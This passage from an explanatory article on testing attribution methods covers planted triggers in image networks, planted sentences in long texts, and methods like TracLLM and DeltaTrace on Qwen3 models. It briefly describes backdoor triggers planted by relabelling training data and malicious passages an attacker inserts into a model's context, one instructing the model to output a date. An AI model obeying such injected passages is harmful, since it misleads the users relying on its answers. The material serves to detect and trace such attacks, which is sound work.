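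This result is worrying because a trigger is a much stronger and more compact cause than most natural ones. But the metric is strict, because it compares each map with the whole trigger, and a network might recognise the smiley by its mouth alone. Based on the trigger's size, a map that marks exactly a quarter of it and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the full mask. The design may also have favoured occlusion, which hides a block of neighbouring pixels at a time, since the triggers were blocks. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion is known to struggle with small features, large features and sets of features.

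They also planted triggers by changing only the labels of images. For example, they relabeled some photographs that already contained a fork as "cicada", so that the network learned to give such pictures that label. These natural triggers worked only 31% to 43% of the time, and the researchers didn't use them to test attribution methods. Natural triggers would make a harder and more realistic test if the evaluator kept only the images on which they worked.

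The design would also suit sparse time series. An evaluator could add a five-step pulse to one of ten channels in a few real recordings of 1,000 steps, change their labels and retrain the network. The base rate of pulse values in those recordings would be 0.05%. She would have each altered recording with and without the pulse, so she could measure exactly how much the pulse changes the network's output before scoring any attribution map.

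### A planted passage in a long text

Language models allow a natural version of the same test, because their input can run to thousands of words while a single sentence may determine the answer. The individual inputs here are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

The planted sentence must be the model's only source for the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that existing attribution methods fail when the text overlaps with what the model learned in training. A random code avoids this overlap. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) places a sentence with a random five-character passphrase somewhere in a long passage from public-domain books. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) hides a random number in a similar way and keeps only the cases where the model repeats it correctly. Both the random code and the filter for correct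 answers apply directly to scoring attribution maps, though neither experiment was designed for that. The evaluator can also change the code and check that the answer changes with it.

To test a method, security researchers plant passages that an attacker might use. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) searches a long text for the K passages that contributed most to an output. It divides the text into 2K groups, scores each group, keeps the best K, splits those in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. With 200 passages and K = 5, this takes about six rounds of ten groups. The method found 89% of the malicious passages that one type of attack had inserted into a question-answering dataset.

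Wang and colleagues also explain why simpler methods miss such passages. Ablation gives low scores to redundant passages, such as when one gives a series' release date and another instructs the model to output the same date. Testing each passage on its own misses passages that are only informative together. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" and "Bob is taller than Charlie" must be combined to answer whether Alice or Charlie is taller.

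Newer models make attribution harder because they write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to find several items in a long text. They then measured what share of the key tokens were ranked in the top 10% of the input by AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. The share was 26% when the model answered directly and 9% when it reasoned first, compared with 10% for a random ranking. The model answered correctly both times.

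The map with 9% may be correct. If the model's last line of reasoning already contains the code, the final answer depends mostly on that line, and a correct map of the answer credits that line. But the user wants to know which part of the original text the code came from. Pan and colleagues propose FlashTrace, which uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights to trace those tokens back too, repeating this several times if necessary.

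*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed comparison so far, and explains the reasoning and the answer together. Its method runs the model on the original text and on a copy in which end-of-text markers replace the tokens under study, then divides the difference in the log-probability of the whole response among those tokens. As with Integrated Gradients, the scores add up to the total difference.

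In six of the tasks, the text contains planted sentences that link keys to numbers, and the question asks for two, four or eight of those numbers. Each task has 100 examples. For five of the seven methods, the table shows the percentage of planted tokens that each method ranked in the top 10% of the input on Qwen3-8B.

| Task | Perturbation | Information Flow Routes | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
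|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 keys | 39 | 47 | 21 | 46 | 67 |
| 4 keys | 9 | 33 | 20 | 40 | 47 |
| 8 keys | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 values of one key | 25 | 58 | 25 | 53 | 78 |
| 4 values of one key | 16 | 45 | 24 | 49 | 57 |
| 8 values of one key | 8 | 18 | 16 | 20 | 25 |

DeltaTrace did best on every task, but Liang and colleagues were testing their own method, and even its results were poor with eight keys. On that task, all the other methods, including the two left out of the table, did worse than a random ranking, which would find 10%. Eight planted sentences may also be too long to fit within the 10% limit. If they made up 20% of the text, a perfect map could find only half. That would explain some of the decline from two keys to eight, but not the results below chance.

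The researchers also ran a masking test, which replaced the top-ranked tokens in 20 steps. On the three tasks with several keys, FlashTrace had the better masking score, although DeltaTrace had found more of the planted tokens. The same happened on a second model, Qwen3.5-9B. With four keys on that model, FlashTrace had a masking score of 0.14, where lower is better, and found 39% of the planted tokens, while DeltaTrace scored 0.16 and found 54%. This looks like the conflict that Baer and colleagues observed. However, on Qwen3.5-9B, FlashTrace traced the reasoning back once for the masking test and three times for the planted-token test, so its two scores come from different maps.

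### An order of testing

Each of these tests leaves some uncertainty that an earlier, simpler test can resolve, so it makes sense to start with data for which the evaluator knows most about the right answer and move towards the data she cares about.

| Stage | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| White-box function | The method can recover the inputs of this kind of function, with this reference input | The method, its settings or the metric is at fault, because there is no trained network |
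| Trained model on planted data | The method works for this type of network at this base rate | The method is at fault, provided that redrawing cells has shown which ones the network uses |
| Planted trigger in a realistic model | The method can find a strong, known cause in a large network | The method may miss other causes of that size, even strong ones |
| Masking on real data | The output depends more on the top-ranked inputs than on random ones, under this replacement | The map is no better than a random ranking in this test, or redundancy or the replacement hides the difference |

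If a method fails on a white-box function that resembles the real task, the evaluator should find out why before testing it further. Sometimes the failure comes from how the method defines attribution. For example, Integrated Gradients assigns zero attribution to one input of min(x₁, x₂). In such cases, the evaluator can decide whether the definition suits their purpose.

In the second and third stages, the planted signal should resemble the one she expects in practice. If a real alarm depends on three or four measurements, passing a test with a trigger that covers 8% of an image is weak evidence that the method will work on that alarm. The test should match her application in the number of relevant inputs, the length of the series and the type of network. It should also include a baseline that ignores the model, such as an edge detector or a map of the largest input values.

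Masking comes last because it is the only one of the four tests that uses the actual model on the actual data, and because it is the hardest to interpret. She should run it with at least two replacement values, in small steps and for each class separately. If the top five measurements pass, she can tell a doctor that masking them lowered the alarm probability more than masking five random ones did. She can't say that only those five mattered, or that they show what is wrong with the patient.
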